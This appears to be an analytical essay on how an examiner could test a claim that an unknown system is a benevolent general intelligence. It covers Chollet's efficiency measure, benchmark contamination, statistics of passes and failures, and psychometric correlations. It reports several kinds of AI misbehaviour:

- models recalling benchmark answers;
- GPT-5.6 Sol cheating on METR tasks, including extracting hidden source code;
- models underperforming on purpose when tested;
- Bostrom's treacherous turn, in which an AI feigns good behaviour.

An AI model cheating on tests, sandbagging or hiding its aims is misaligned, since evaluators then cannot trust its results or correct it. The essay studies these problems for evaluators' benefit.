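A test score means different things depending on how the test-taker prepared. Suppose two pupils score 90 percent in a mathematics exam. One studied the textbook, while the other spent a month on an old paper that happened to contain most of the same questions. You would expect the first pupil to do much better on a different exam.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough practice. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations with a good response to each. In a new situation, it copies the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, this program could master any given video game, but it would be useless at everything else.

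We rarely worry about an unknown training history with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have let her learn many other things. A chess program, however, may play well because its programmers learned the game and built what they knew into it.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. With some of his subscripts left out, the formula is

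$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task from some chosen range, $\theta_T$ is the score that counts as mastering it, and $\omega_T$ is the value that somebody places on mastering it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, which means everything the system sees, does and hears about its results while it learns the task. $P_C$ is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches $\theta_T$.
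- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalization difficulty, $P_T$ is the system's priors and $E_{T,C}$ is its experience.

Chollet measures the last three by program length, as Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of environments. Each task has a shortest program that does it well enough. The *priors* are the fraction of this program that the system contains before it starts to learn. Irrelevant knowledge doesn't count, so a library of chess openings adds almost nothing to a system's priors for translation.

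Each step of training can offer relevant information that the system does not yet have. The *experience* is the sum of this information over all steps, divided by the length of the program. Repeating something the system has already learned adds nothing to the total, but information it failed to learn counts again if the next step repeats it.

The *generalization difficulty* is the fraction of the program that you would still have to write if you had the untrained system and the shortest program that got everything right in training. Suppose that in training the right answer is no for −0.75 and yes for 0.15. The simplest rule is to answer yes for every number above zero. If the test number is −0.1 and the right answer is yes, that rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and gave the answer of the nearer one would succeed. The difficulty is above zero because the simplest rule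 that fits the training examples does not pass the test.

Suppose two systems both sort customers' complaints with 90 percent accuracy, the shortest program that accurate is 1,000 bits long, and each system contained 200 of those bits at the start. The first system saw 100 examples. Each example provided 5 new bits, for a total of 500, and the system worked out the other 300 itself. Its priors are 0.2, its experience is 0.5 and the generalization difficulty is 0.3, so the fraction in the formula is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43.

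The second system saw a million examples. Each also contained 5 bits that it lacked, but it learned so little from each example that most of those bits were repeats. Its experience is 5,000,000/1,000 = 5,000, and the fraction is 0.3/5,000.2, or about 0.00006. By Chollet's measure, the first system is about 7,000 times as intelligent at this task. The gap is probably even larger, because a million examples would leave the second system less to work out.

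The examiner sees only that both systems score 90 percent. She can't calculate the denominator, even if she learns how many examples each system was trained on. If the second system had learned all it needed from its first 100 examples and the other 999,900 only repeated them, its experience would also be 0.5. She could count the system as untrained on the day she received it, but then everything it had learned earlier would count as priors, which she doesn't know either. Chollet admits that measuring priors fully would generally be impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, but the examiner can't tell which systems those are.

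The examiner will test a few hundred tasks and draw a conclusion about thousands, so she has to know whether the system had special practice at the ones she tested. This is true even if the stranger's written definition is a level of performance, which a system can meet no matter how slowly it learned. A patient, similarly, wants a surgeon who operates well, however long the training took. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, and Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one.

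In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a pupil's SAT score, and notes that language models train on far more practice material than a pupil would cover in that time. He calls it a logical fallacy to infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. Success therefore can't prove how the system solved the problem, but the examiner is only comparing the probabilities of different explanations.

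### How a careful test became contaminated

A test is contaminated for a system if the test problems, or close relatives of them, were in the system's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case in detail. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A system gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The system succeeds if the fixed code passes tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

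The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test were responsible. It chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). The hidden tests for 49 of these required details that the report didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name. The tests for another 26 checked for extra features that the report didn't mention, and the other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

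Those 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the full set. If nobody could solve them without inside information, a system without it could score at most 83.6 percent, and a score of 95 percent would be evidence of contamination rather than skill.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter that the problem statement didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter, a fact recorded in the project's public release notes.

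OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem over 15 turns. Each reproduced the original correction, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen some of the problems in training, but did not estimate how many points this had added to their scores.

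The examiner can ask the stranger's system similar questions. If it recites the answers to a published test, she should discard that test. If it doesn't, she has learned little, because the stranger may have told it not to, or training on the test may have helped it even if it can't recite the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that test too. Better models or exposure to the problems could explain such a rise.

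### Secret problems and fresh ones

One remedy is to keep the problems secret. Chollet did this with part of ARC, the set of abstract puzzles he introduced with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet published 800 puzzles and held back 200.

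A secret set of problems rules out training on those exact problems, provided that nobody who builds a system has seen them. The research organization Epoch AI keeps several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, called FrontierMath Tiers 1–4. According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, OpenAI funded the set's creation. Funding a test doesn't amount to cheating, and anyone who reads an OpenAI model's score can take the funding into account. But the examiner doesn't know who built the stranger's system, so she can't take any such connection into account.

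The problems also stop being secret once testing starts. The system runs on a machine that the examiner doesn't control, so the stranger can record every problem she sends, and she can use each one only once. Even a problem that never leaked may resemble published ones. In the 1960s a researcher called Evans wrote a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet points out that a developer who knows the type of puzzle can work out the general solution and put it into the program, which then does well on puzzles that the developer has never seen.

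The examiner can write new problems instead of guarding old ones. No system can have trained on the text of a problem written after its training ended. The stranger won't say when training ended and might update the system overnight, so the examiner should write her problems on the morning of the test.

But a newly written text may restate an old problem. Roitblat discusses a well-known puzzle that involves cutting two opposite corners off a chessboard and trying to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. This is impossible, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. If the examiner rewrites the puzzle as a story about tiling a bathroom, the system may reason about the colours or recognize the puzzle and remember the answer. She can instead remove one square of each colour, which makes the covering possible, and see whether the system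 still answers that it is impossible, but puzzle books include that version too.

Working mathematicians can supply better problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project called First Proof, whose contributors submit problems they solved in their own research but whose proofs they never published. The organizers therefore know that each problem has a solution and roughly how hard it is. In the second round they tested four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Thirty referees had to review 39 submissions, and the organizers would have to repeat this work for every new system.

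### Generated problems

A program that generates mazes or game levels can produce more of them than any lookup table could hold. A system tested on them can't rely on stored answers alone, but it may have practised on similar ones. If the stranger has the generator, or can write one like it, he can train his system on as many examples as he wants. Chollet adds that someone could work out the generator's rules, which are probably simple because a person had to write them, and so solve all of its problems at once.

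OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, shows that extensive practice can hide a system's weaknesses. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat some of the best human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet suggests changing the game and not just the level, by measuring how quickly a system trained on Dota 2 learns related games that its developers didn't know would be in the test. But the examiner can't be sure that any such game is new to the stranger's system.

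In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025) tries to make earlier training useless by removing everything familiar. His tests give a system sequences of meaningless ten-bit signals, and it has to learn to predict the next one. He accepts that somebody could build an unintelligent system to pass these published tests, so a pass is informative only if the developers didn't know them. He also requires that a system start without any knowledge of its environment, but says that no test can verify this. Comparing several fresh copies of a system would not reveal knowledge that they all share.

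### Learning inside the test

Chollet also proposes letting the system learn during the test. It would ask for an example, propose an answer, get feedback, and continue until it was reliably right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. For example, an examiner could invent a small language with its own word order and plurals, then correct the system's translations until it got twenty new sentences right in a row. A system that only stored her corrections would keep failing on new sentences. The examiner would also have a complete record of the system's practice during the session.

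She has no record of its preparation. Suppose the shortest program that translates her language is 1,000 bits long. System A trained on thousands of invented languages and already contains 900 of the bits. It gets 50 from her corrections and works out the last 50. System B starts with 200, gets 400 from her and works out 400. The fraction in Chollet's formula is 50/950 for A, or about 0.05, and 400/600 for B, or about 0.67, so by his measure B is nearly 13 times as intelligent. But A appears to be a much faster learner, because it needs an eighth as much information from her.

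Measuring learning inside the test therefore answers only part of Chollet's objection. It accounts for experience but not for priors.

A test of generalization needs some regularity, and the stranger may have prepared his system for that kind of regularity. If the examiner chose the plural of every word at random, no training would help the system guess them, but it could only memorize them, not generalize. She can instead choose an odd regularity, such as a verb ending that depends on the first word of the previous sentence. She should also record how well the system does before her first correction. A good start shows that it already had relevant knowledge, but a bad start doesn't show that it had none, since a well-prepared system may need one example to recognize what kind of language it is facing.

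Slow learning is easier to interpret. The generalization difficulty can't exceed 1, so the fraction in the formula can't exceed $1/E$, whatever the priors are. If the system's experience in the session alone comes to 50, the fraction is at most 0.02, and no fact about the system's history could raise that limit. So the examiner can show that a system learns her language inefficiently by Chollet's measure, provided it was trying, but not that it learns efficiently.

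### Problems that nobody had solved

The surest way to exclude stored answers is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues them. In August 2026, 652 were still open. Epoch AI tested five models on 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as especially interesting and difficult.

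Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The models had no internet access, but they had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it had cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

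They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, it resolved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once. It succeeded every time on two of them, in two attempts out of four on another, and in one out of three on each of the last two. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the others, all failed. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run.

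One of the five is a question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, the largest number can be less than that fraction of $2^n$.

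Astra can't have memorized these proofs, since nobody is known to have found them before, but it could still have used methods it learned in training. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, one that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to judge how new an idea is.

Failure on these problems is only weak evidence against a claim of general intelligence. Nearly every mathematician would fail too, and a model may find an argument that it can't write out in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites a proof of another Erdős conjecture that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

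Open problems also get solved over time. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before a model's training ended. The examiner doesn't know when the stranger's system finished training, so she would have to leave out all 17. She also can't cut his system off from the internet or limit what he spends on it. If it sends her a proof of one of the other 51, she won't know whether it cost $200 or $2 million to produce, but a computer can still check the proof.

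### What the examiner can do without a history

Two of these remedies require no knowledge of the system's origin. She can set problems that she has just written and will use only once, or problems that nobody has solved. The system cannot have stored answers to either kind, but it may have practised on closely related problems.

So she can't verify the stranger's claim if he uses Chollet's definition. If he instead defines general intelligence as a level of performance over an agreed list of tasks, she can test the claim without knowing how the system was trained. After he has handed over the system, she can draw tasks from the list at random and write a new problem for each. He can't have prepared the system specially for those tasks, because he didn't know which ones she would draw. He may have prepared it for the whole list, but if that preparation worked, the system can do everything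 on the list, as he claimed.

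## What a finite set of passes and failures shows

Suppose the agreed list contains several thousand tasks, and the stranger's system passes all 300 that the examiner draws at random. She still has to decide what this implies about the tasks she didn't draw and about tasks that aren't on the list.

### Three hundred passes

Let $p$ be the system's failure rate, the probability that it fails a task drawn at random from the list. It passes all of $n$ independently drawn tasks with probability $(1-p)^n$. A system with a failure rate of 5 percent would pass 300 in a row only about once in five million attempts, so 300 straight passes are enough to safely reject that rate. They aren't enough to reject a rate of 0.1 percent, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 74 percent of the time.

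By convention, she rejects any failure rate that would make such a good result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate that she can't reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 passes and no failures, the examiner can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. If the system had failed one of the 300, the limit would be about 1.6 percent, and with two failures it would be about 2.1 percent.

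The 95 percent describes the method, not this particular system. If she tested many systems this way, she would set the limit too low for at most 5 percent of them. The probability that the stranger's system fails less than 1 percent of the time also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

The number of tasks needed depends on the definition. A Competent AGI must reach the required level on *most* of the list. A system that could do only half of it would pass five random tasks in a row with probability 1/32, or about 3 percent, so five passes are enough at the 95 percent standard. Sixty passes out of 100 would also be enough, because such a system would pass 60 or more less than 3 percent of the time. But Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on every ability, and no sample can establish that. Even 3,000 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

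These calculations treat each task as either passed or failed. But to find out whether the system matches the median skilled adult at one task, she may need to give dozens of problems to both the system and a group of skilled adults. The draws also have to be independent. If she takes ten questions from each of thirty spreadsheets, and the system either understands a spreadsheet or doesn't, her 300 results give about as much information as thirty independent ones, and the limit rises to 10 percent.

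### Tasks outside the pool

The rule of three applies only to tasks drawn from the same pool in the same proportions. Suppose 1 percent of the tasks on the list require the system to remember an instruction from several days earlier, and it fails all of these and passes everything else. There is about a 5 percent chance that the 300 tasks the examiner draws will include none of the memory tasks. If she then uses the system as a secretary, and 40 percent of a secretary's tasks need this kind of memory, it will fail 40 percent of the time.

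When the work changes, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of $k$ if no kind of task is more than $k$ times as common in the new work as on the list. The limit then becomes $3k/n$. For the secretary, $k$ is 40, so the limit after 300 passes is 40 percent. But if the new work includes a kind of task that is missing from the list, no value of $k$ is large enough, and the 300 passes put no limit on the failure rate.

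People usually expect a general intelligence to handle tasks that nobody thought to list. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who assumes he knows the relevant sports in advance and designs a robot for handball and badminton. The robot excels at both but fails at polo. They recommend testing on a diverse and representative sample of tasks instead of a fixed set. This is good advice, but an examiner can draw a representative sample only from tasks that somebody has already described.

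In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) borrows a method from data science called group testing, which leaves whole groups of examples out of a system's training and then tests the system on them. For instance, developers could remove every text on some subject in one language from the training data, then ask the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language. This directly measures how far an ability extends beyond the examples a system was trained on. The examiner can't use this method because she doesn't control the training. She can ask people who have never seen the list to invent more tasks, but this adds only tasks that those people would think of.

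To go further, she needs a reason to think a system that succeeds at some kinds of task will also succeed at others. Psychologists have such a reason when they test people.

### Why a few tests are enough for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that later researchers have confirmed this across many populations and sets of tests. A single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores, and it also predicts how well they do in their jobs.

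The usefulness of a test depends on how closely its scores correlate with scores on other tests. Suppose two tests have a correlation of $r$ and their scores follow a bell curve. People who score $z$ standard deviations above average on the first test will on average score $rz$ standard deviations above average on the second, and their scores will vary around that point with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $r$ is 0.7 and someone scores two standard deviations above average on the first test, her expected score on the second is 1.4 standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. She therefore has a 97 or 98 percent chance of scoring above average on the second test. If $r$ were zero, the chance would be 50 percent.

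Psychologists disagree about why people's abilities correlate. Some think that a single mental capacity is responsible, and others that different tests use overlapping skills. An employer can use a test without settling this, because he needs only the correlation and knows that the applicant belongs to the population in which psychologists measured it.

Researchers have recently measured the same correlations across AI models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 language models in which pairs of tests had an average correlation of 0.56. It also describes a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which the average was 0.73 and one factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance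 across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 percent for 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks.

All of these are higher than the usual figures for people, which is some evidence that a few tests tell us more about a language model than about a person. But part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a group of children aged five to eighteen, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the single factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, which is still high.

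The models are also not independent. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them modified copies or blends of a few originals. Even after allowing for this, they found a strong general factor closely related to model size. But the total score was a poor guide to which models were the very best on that factor. Of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent, only one was also in the top 1 percent on the general factor, though about 90 percent were in the top tenth.

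Developers can also weaken the correlation through training. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions had more ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark, but less ability specific to a benchmark of "soft" reasoning. The second effect was much less consistent.

The general factor may have become less dominant. In Krakauer's data on four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to release models specialized for reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the later figure can't establish a trend because it comes from just four models.

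Krakauer also reports that after he removed the general factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialization. But the average isn't evidence of specialization, because removing the factor would produce a value close to this anyway. All five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. Which pairs remained positive may still be informative.

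Even a completely reliable high correlation would not be enough for the examiner, because it concerns the order of the models and not their level. If every model scored between 0 and 5 percent on a memory test, in the same order as in mathematics, the correlation could be almost perfect, yet the model that is best at mathematics would still score no more than 5 percent on memory. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage are therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

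The most serious difficulty is that the examiner doesn't know which population the stranger's system belongs to. Krakauer notes that language models are trained on much of the same text, which may be why their scores correlate. If the examiner's identity tests suggest that the system is closely related to known models, she can cautiously use their correlations for the skills that the benchmarks cover. She has no such correlations for a machine of some other design. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions a very small program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. A person with the same scores could probably learn to run a shop, but nobody would expect that of the program.

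### Four designs for a test of breadth

The examiner can't rely on correlations, so she has to test for breadth more directly. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an ambitious design for this, the "anytime" test, meant for people, animals and machines. The subject acts in a series of randomly generated environments and tries to earn rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The environments start very simple and become more complex if the subject does well, and the pace adjusts too. The examiner can stop at any time, but the result becomes more accurate the longer she continues. The score reflects how complex and how fast an environment the subject can handle, not its average reward.

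An examiner can save a lot of time by adjusting the difficulty after each test. Suppose there are 1,000 levels, and the subject passes every level up to its limit and fails every one above it. The examiner can find the limit with ten tests by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. But this depends on the levels getting harder for the subject in the order the designers expected. If a machine can solve level 800 but not level 300, ten tests could give a seriously wrong answer.

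A high score would show that the subject could quickly learn to exploit complicated patterns, but not whether it could write a contract or calm an angry customer. On a simplified prototype of the test, people did not clearly outperform standard learning algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list several possible reasons, including that the patterns were too simple, the prototype didn't adapt to the subject as planned, and nothing in it required social behaviour. They conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly.

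Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the percentage of all human jobs that artificial agents can perform successfully, according to *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021). Thousands of specialized machines could together achieve a high percentage, so the examiner would have to require that one system do all the jobs. She could draw occupations at random from an official list, arrange a trial in each and let ordinary employers judge the results. If the system succeeded in all thirty of thirty trials, she could say with 95 percent confidence that it would fail in fewer than one in ten of the occupations on the list.

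Such a result would come close to meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, although the charter requires a system to outperform people, not just do their jobs acceptably. The test would also be slow and expensive. A system without a body would fail as a plumber, whatever its cognitive abilities, and if she leaves out physical jobs, her conclusion covers only non-physical ones.

A whole job tests more than the separate tasks it contains. Hawkins suggests a simulated office in which a system processes documents according to a manual whose rules occasionally conflict. In the easiest version, the system is told which rules may conflict and what to do about it. In the hardest, it is told only to process the documents in the inbox according to the manual, so it has to notice the conflicts itself and decide whether to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. A system could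 therefore do well on the easiest version and still do the job poorly.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that combines work with the free questioning of Turing's game. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. A judge designs several days of work that the subject doesn't know about in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

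Ng objects to fixed sets of questions because developers adjust their models to them, at least indirectly, and because any one set covers only a narrow part of intelligence. A judge who can choose any work avoids the first problem, but a pass in one piece of work is weak evidence of breadth. By the exact version of the formula, a single pass on a randomly drawn task excludes only failure rates above 95 percent. A shrewd judge who aims for the system's weak points will learn more, but can't put a number on it, because the rule of three requires random draws. Ng doesn't say how many judges or pieces of work a pass should require, but the examiner would want dozens of both.

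The several days are useful because they leave time for training, mistakes and correction, but a hidden person could also use that time to help. The examiner would therefore have to combine Ng's test with her earlier tests of speed and volume, perhaps by having the stranger's system work in fifty call centres at once.

Šprogar's Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB) takes the opposite approach, combining a very narrow set of signal-prediction tasks with an extremely strict standard. It has twelve tests, one for each requirement, and a system must pass them all. Nine of the tests use random inputs, and a system must pass each of these 5,000 times without a failure. By the rule of three, 5,000 straight passes put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.06 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but that limit applies only to tests of the same kind.

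Šprogar proposes that anything with human-level general intelligence must meet all twelve requirements, so his testbed is meant to rule systems out. He doesn't claim that a pass would prove general intelligence. He released the testbed in April 2025 and reports no independently verified pass.

However, a failure is only as informative as the requirements are plausible, and some of them are very questionable. One requires that a system be unable to learn a repeating sequence in which the same bit is on twice in a row, because a neuron can't fire again immediately after firing. A system that could learn such sequences as well as all the permitted ones would fail because of this extra ability. Another requirement excludes any system whose internal state changes partly at random. Some tests also compare the internal states of several copies of the system, so the examiner would need the stranger's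 help to run them. She would learn more from giving the system thirty random jobs than from repeating a test like this 5,000 times.

### What failure shows

Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity explains why failures are hard to interpret. A disposition is roughly a list of statements of the form "if the system receives this input, it produces this output". For a capacity, each statement also mentions the system's internal state: "if it is in this state and receives this input, it produces this output". In people, these states include beliefs and desires, and in a machine they may be as simple as having its fuses intact. A system can therefore have the capacity to act intelligently without the disposition to do so, as in Block's example of a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest.

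The examiner chooses the inputs but can't see or set the system's internal state. When the system fails a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but be in the wrong state to use it. The examiner's instructions may have been unclear, or the software around the model may have been unsuitable. That software can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on one test show. A system may also deliberately do worse than it can if it has a reason to, perhaps only when it detects signs that it is being tested.

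People have made this mistake about other people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe Kate Allatt, who was almost completely paralysed by locked-in syndrome. Those around her assumed that she was in a vegetative state until they realized that she could spell out words by blinking. If they had kept asking her to speak or raise a hand, she would have failed every time, and they would have learned no more about her mind than they had from the first few failures.

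Bayes' theorem shows why repeating failed tests under the same set-up adds little evidence. Suppose an examiner gives a system fifty easy tasks and it fails them all. She thinks an AGI would pass nearly all of them under the right conditions, but that there is a one-in-ten chance that something about her set-up would prevent it from passing any. An AGI would then fail all fifty with a probability of about 0.1, and a weak chatbot with a probability of about 1, so the failures reduce the odds that the system is an AGI rather than a weak chatbot by a factor of about ten. Fifty more failures would hardly change the odds, because the same fault would explain them too. But if the system also failed under three other set-ups, each with its own independent one-in-ten chance of such a fault, the odds would fall by a factor of about 10,000 in total.

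She should therefore vary the instructions, the tools and the time allowed before concluding that the system can't do something. She should also let the stranger prepare it, without telling him the problems. He presumably knows best how to get good results from it and wants it to pass, so if it still fails, he can hardly blame her instructions.

Failures are more informative when the system passes similar tasks in the same session. If it follows a user's complicated instructions all week but repeatedly fails to write dates in the French style as she asked, we can rule out that it never received her messages or couldn't understand them. This makes an inability to remember much more likely, though the system could still be failing on purpose.

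A score is thus a lower bound on what a system can do, provided its passes didn't come from cheating or luck. "This is not an AGI" is therefore also hard to verify, and much harder under some definitions than others. An examiner can refute a claim of full marks on ten abilities by establishing one real inability, but to refute a claim that a system is a Competent AGI, she has to establish inabilities across at least half the list. Often she can say only that the claim is unsupported, which is enough reason not to buy the system but doesn't justify treating it as harmless.

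### Passes that may not count

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on which passes the examiner accepts. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated on the software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

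| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, passes five honestly, fails two and cheats on three. Its success rate is 50 percent if the cheating counts as failure, 71 percent if the examiner leaves out those three tasks, and 80 percent if the cheating counts as success. Counting it as failure assumes that the model would have failed all three tasks without cheating, and counting it as success assumes that it would have passed them all. We don't know how many it would have passed, because a model may cheat on a task whether or not it could have done it honestly.

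The gap in METR's results is much wider because its suite contains few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

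METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. The examiner couldn't use either kind of evidence for the stranger's system, because she doesn't know who made it or what it is related to.

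She is also likely to miss more of the cheating. METR had access to the model's raw written reasoning, while the stranger may show her only the finished work. If she sets a programming task and checks the result with automatic tests, she can't tell a system that found and copied the expected answer from one that wrote the program itself. She can reduce this risk by keeping the answers on a separate computer and having people inspect the work. Otherwise she may count cheating as success, in which case the system's score is no longer a lower bound on its ability.

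## Testing for benevolence

The stranger also claimed that his system is benevolent, so the examiner spends a month testing how it behaves. She asks it to help with a blackmail letter, and it declines. She leaves a customer's bank details where it could copy them, and it doesn't. When it makes a mistake in an invoice, it tells her. These results support the claim that its aims are good, but not as strongly as a month of correct proofs would support the claim that it can prove theorems. Nobody can fake a proof that survives checking, but a system with bad aims could behave well for a month if it had a reason to.

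In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described why an AI might behave well in tests without being benevolent. The excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* begins with driverless trucks and military drones that have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. It cooperates more as they increase its intelligence, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and then pursues its own aims without warning once it is strong enough.

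The trend in this story is a real decline in accidents, which often come from a lack of ability and so become rarer as systems improve. But the early trucks and drones could not have shown treachery, whatever their aims, because they lacked the ability it requires.

An AI can turn against people without having lied to them first. According to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a weak agent may seem to care about others because coordinating and trading with them is the best way to get what it wants. That reason disappears once it can take what it wants by force. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Tests run before that discovery would have correctly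 shown that the system worked hard to please its sponsor.

Bostrom's story shows that a system with bad aims can behave well under test, but not how often this happens. Suppose the examiner starts out 60 percent confident that the system has good aims, 30 percent that it has bad aims her tests would reveal, and 10 percent that it has bad aims they would never reveal. A long clean record rules out the second possibility. Her confidence in good aims rises to 60/70, or about 86 percent, which is the highest that tests of this kind can take it. Her estimate for hidden bad aims also rises, from 10 to about 14 percent.

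### The same conduct with opposite aims

When the system warns a customer that an investment is a fraud, we naturally infer that it wants the customer to keep his money. This inference assumes that the system is reasonably good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without some such assumption, an agent's behaviour is compatible with any preferences.

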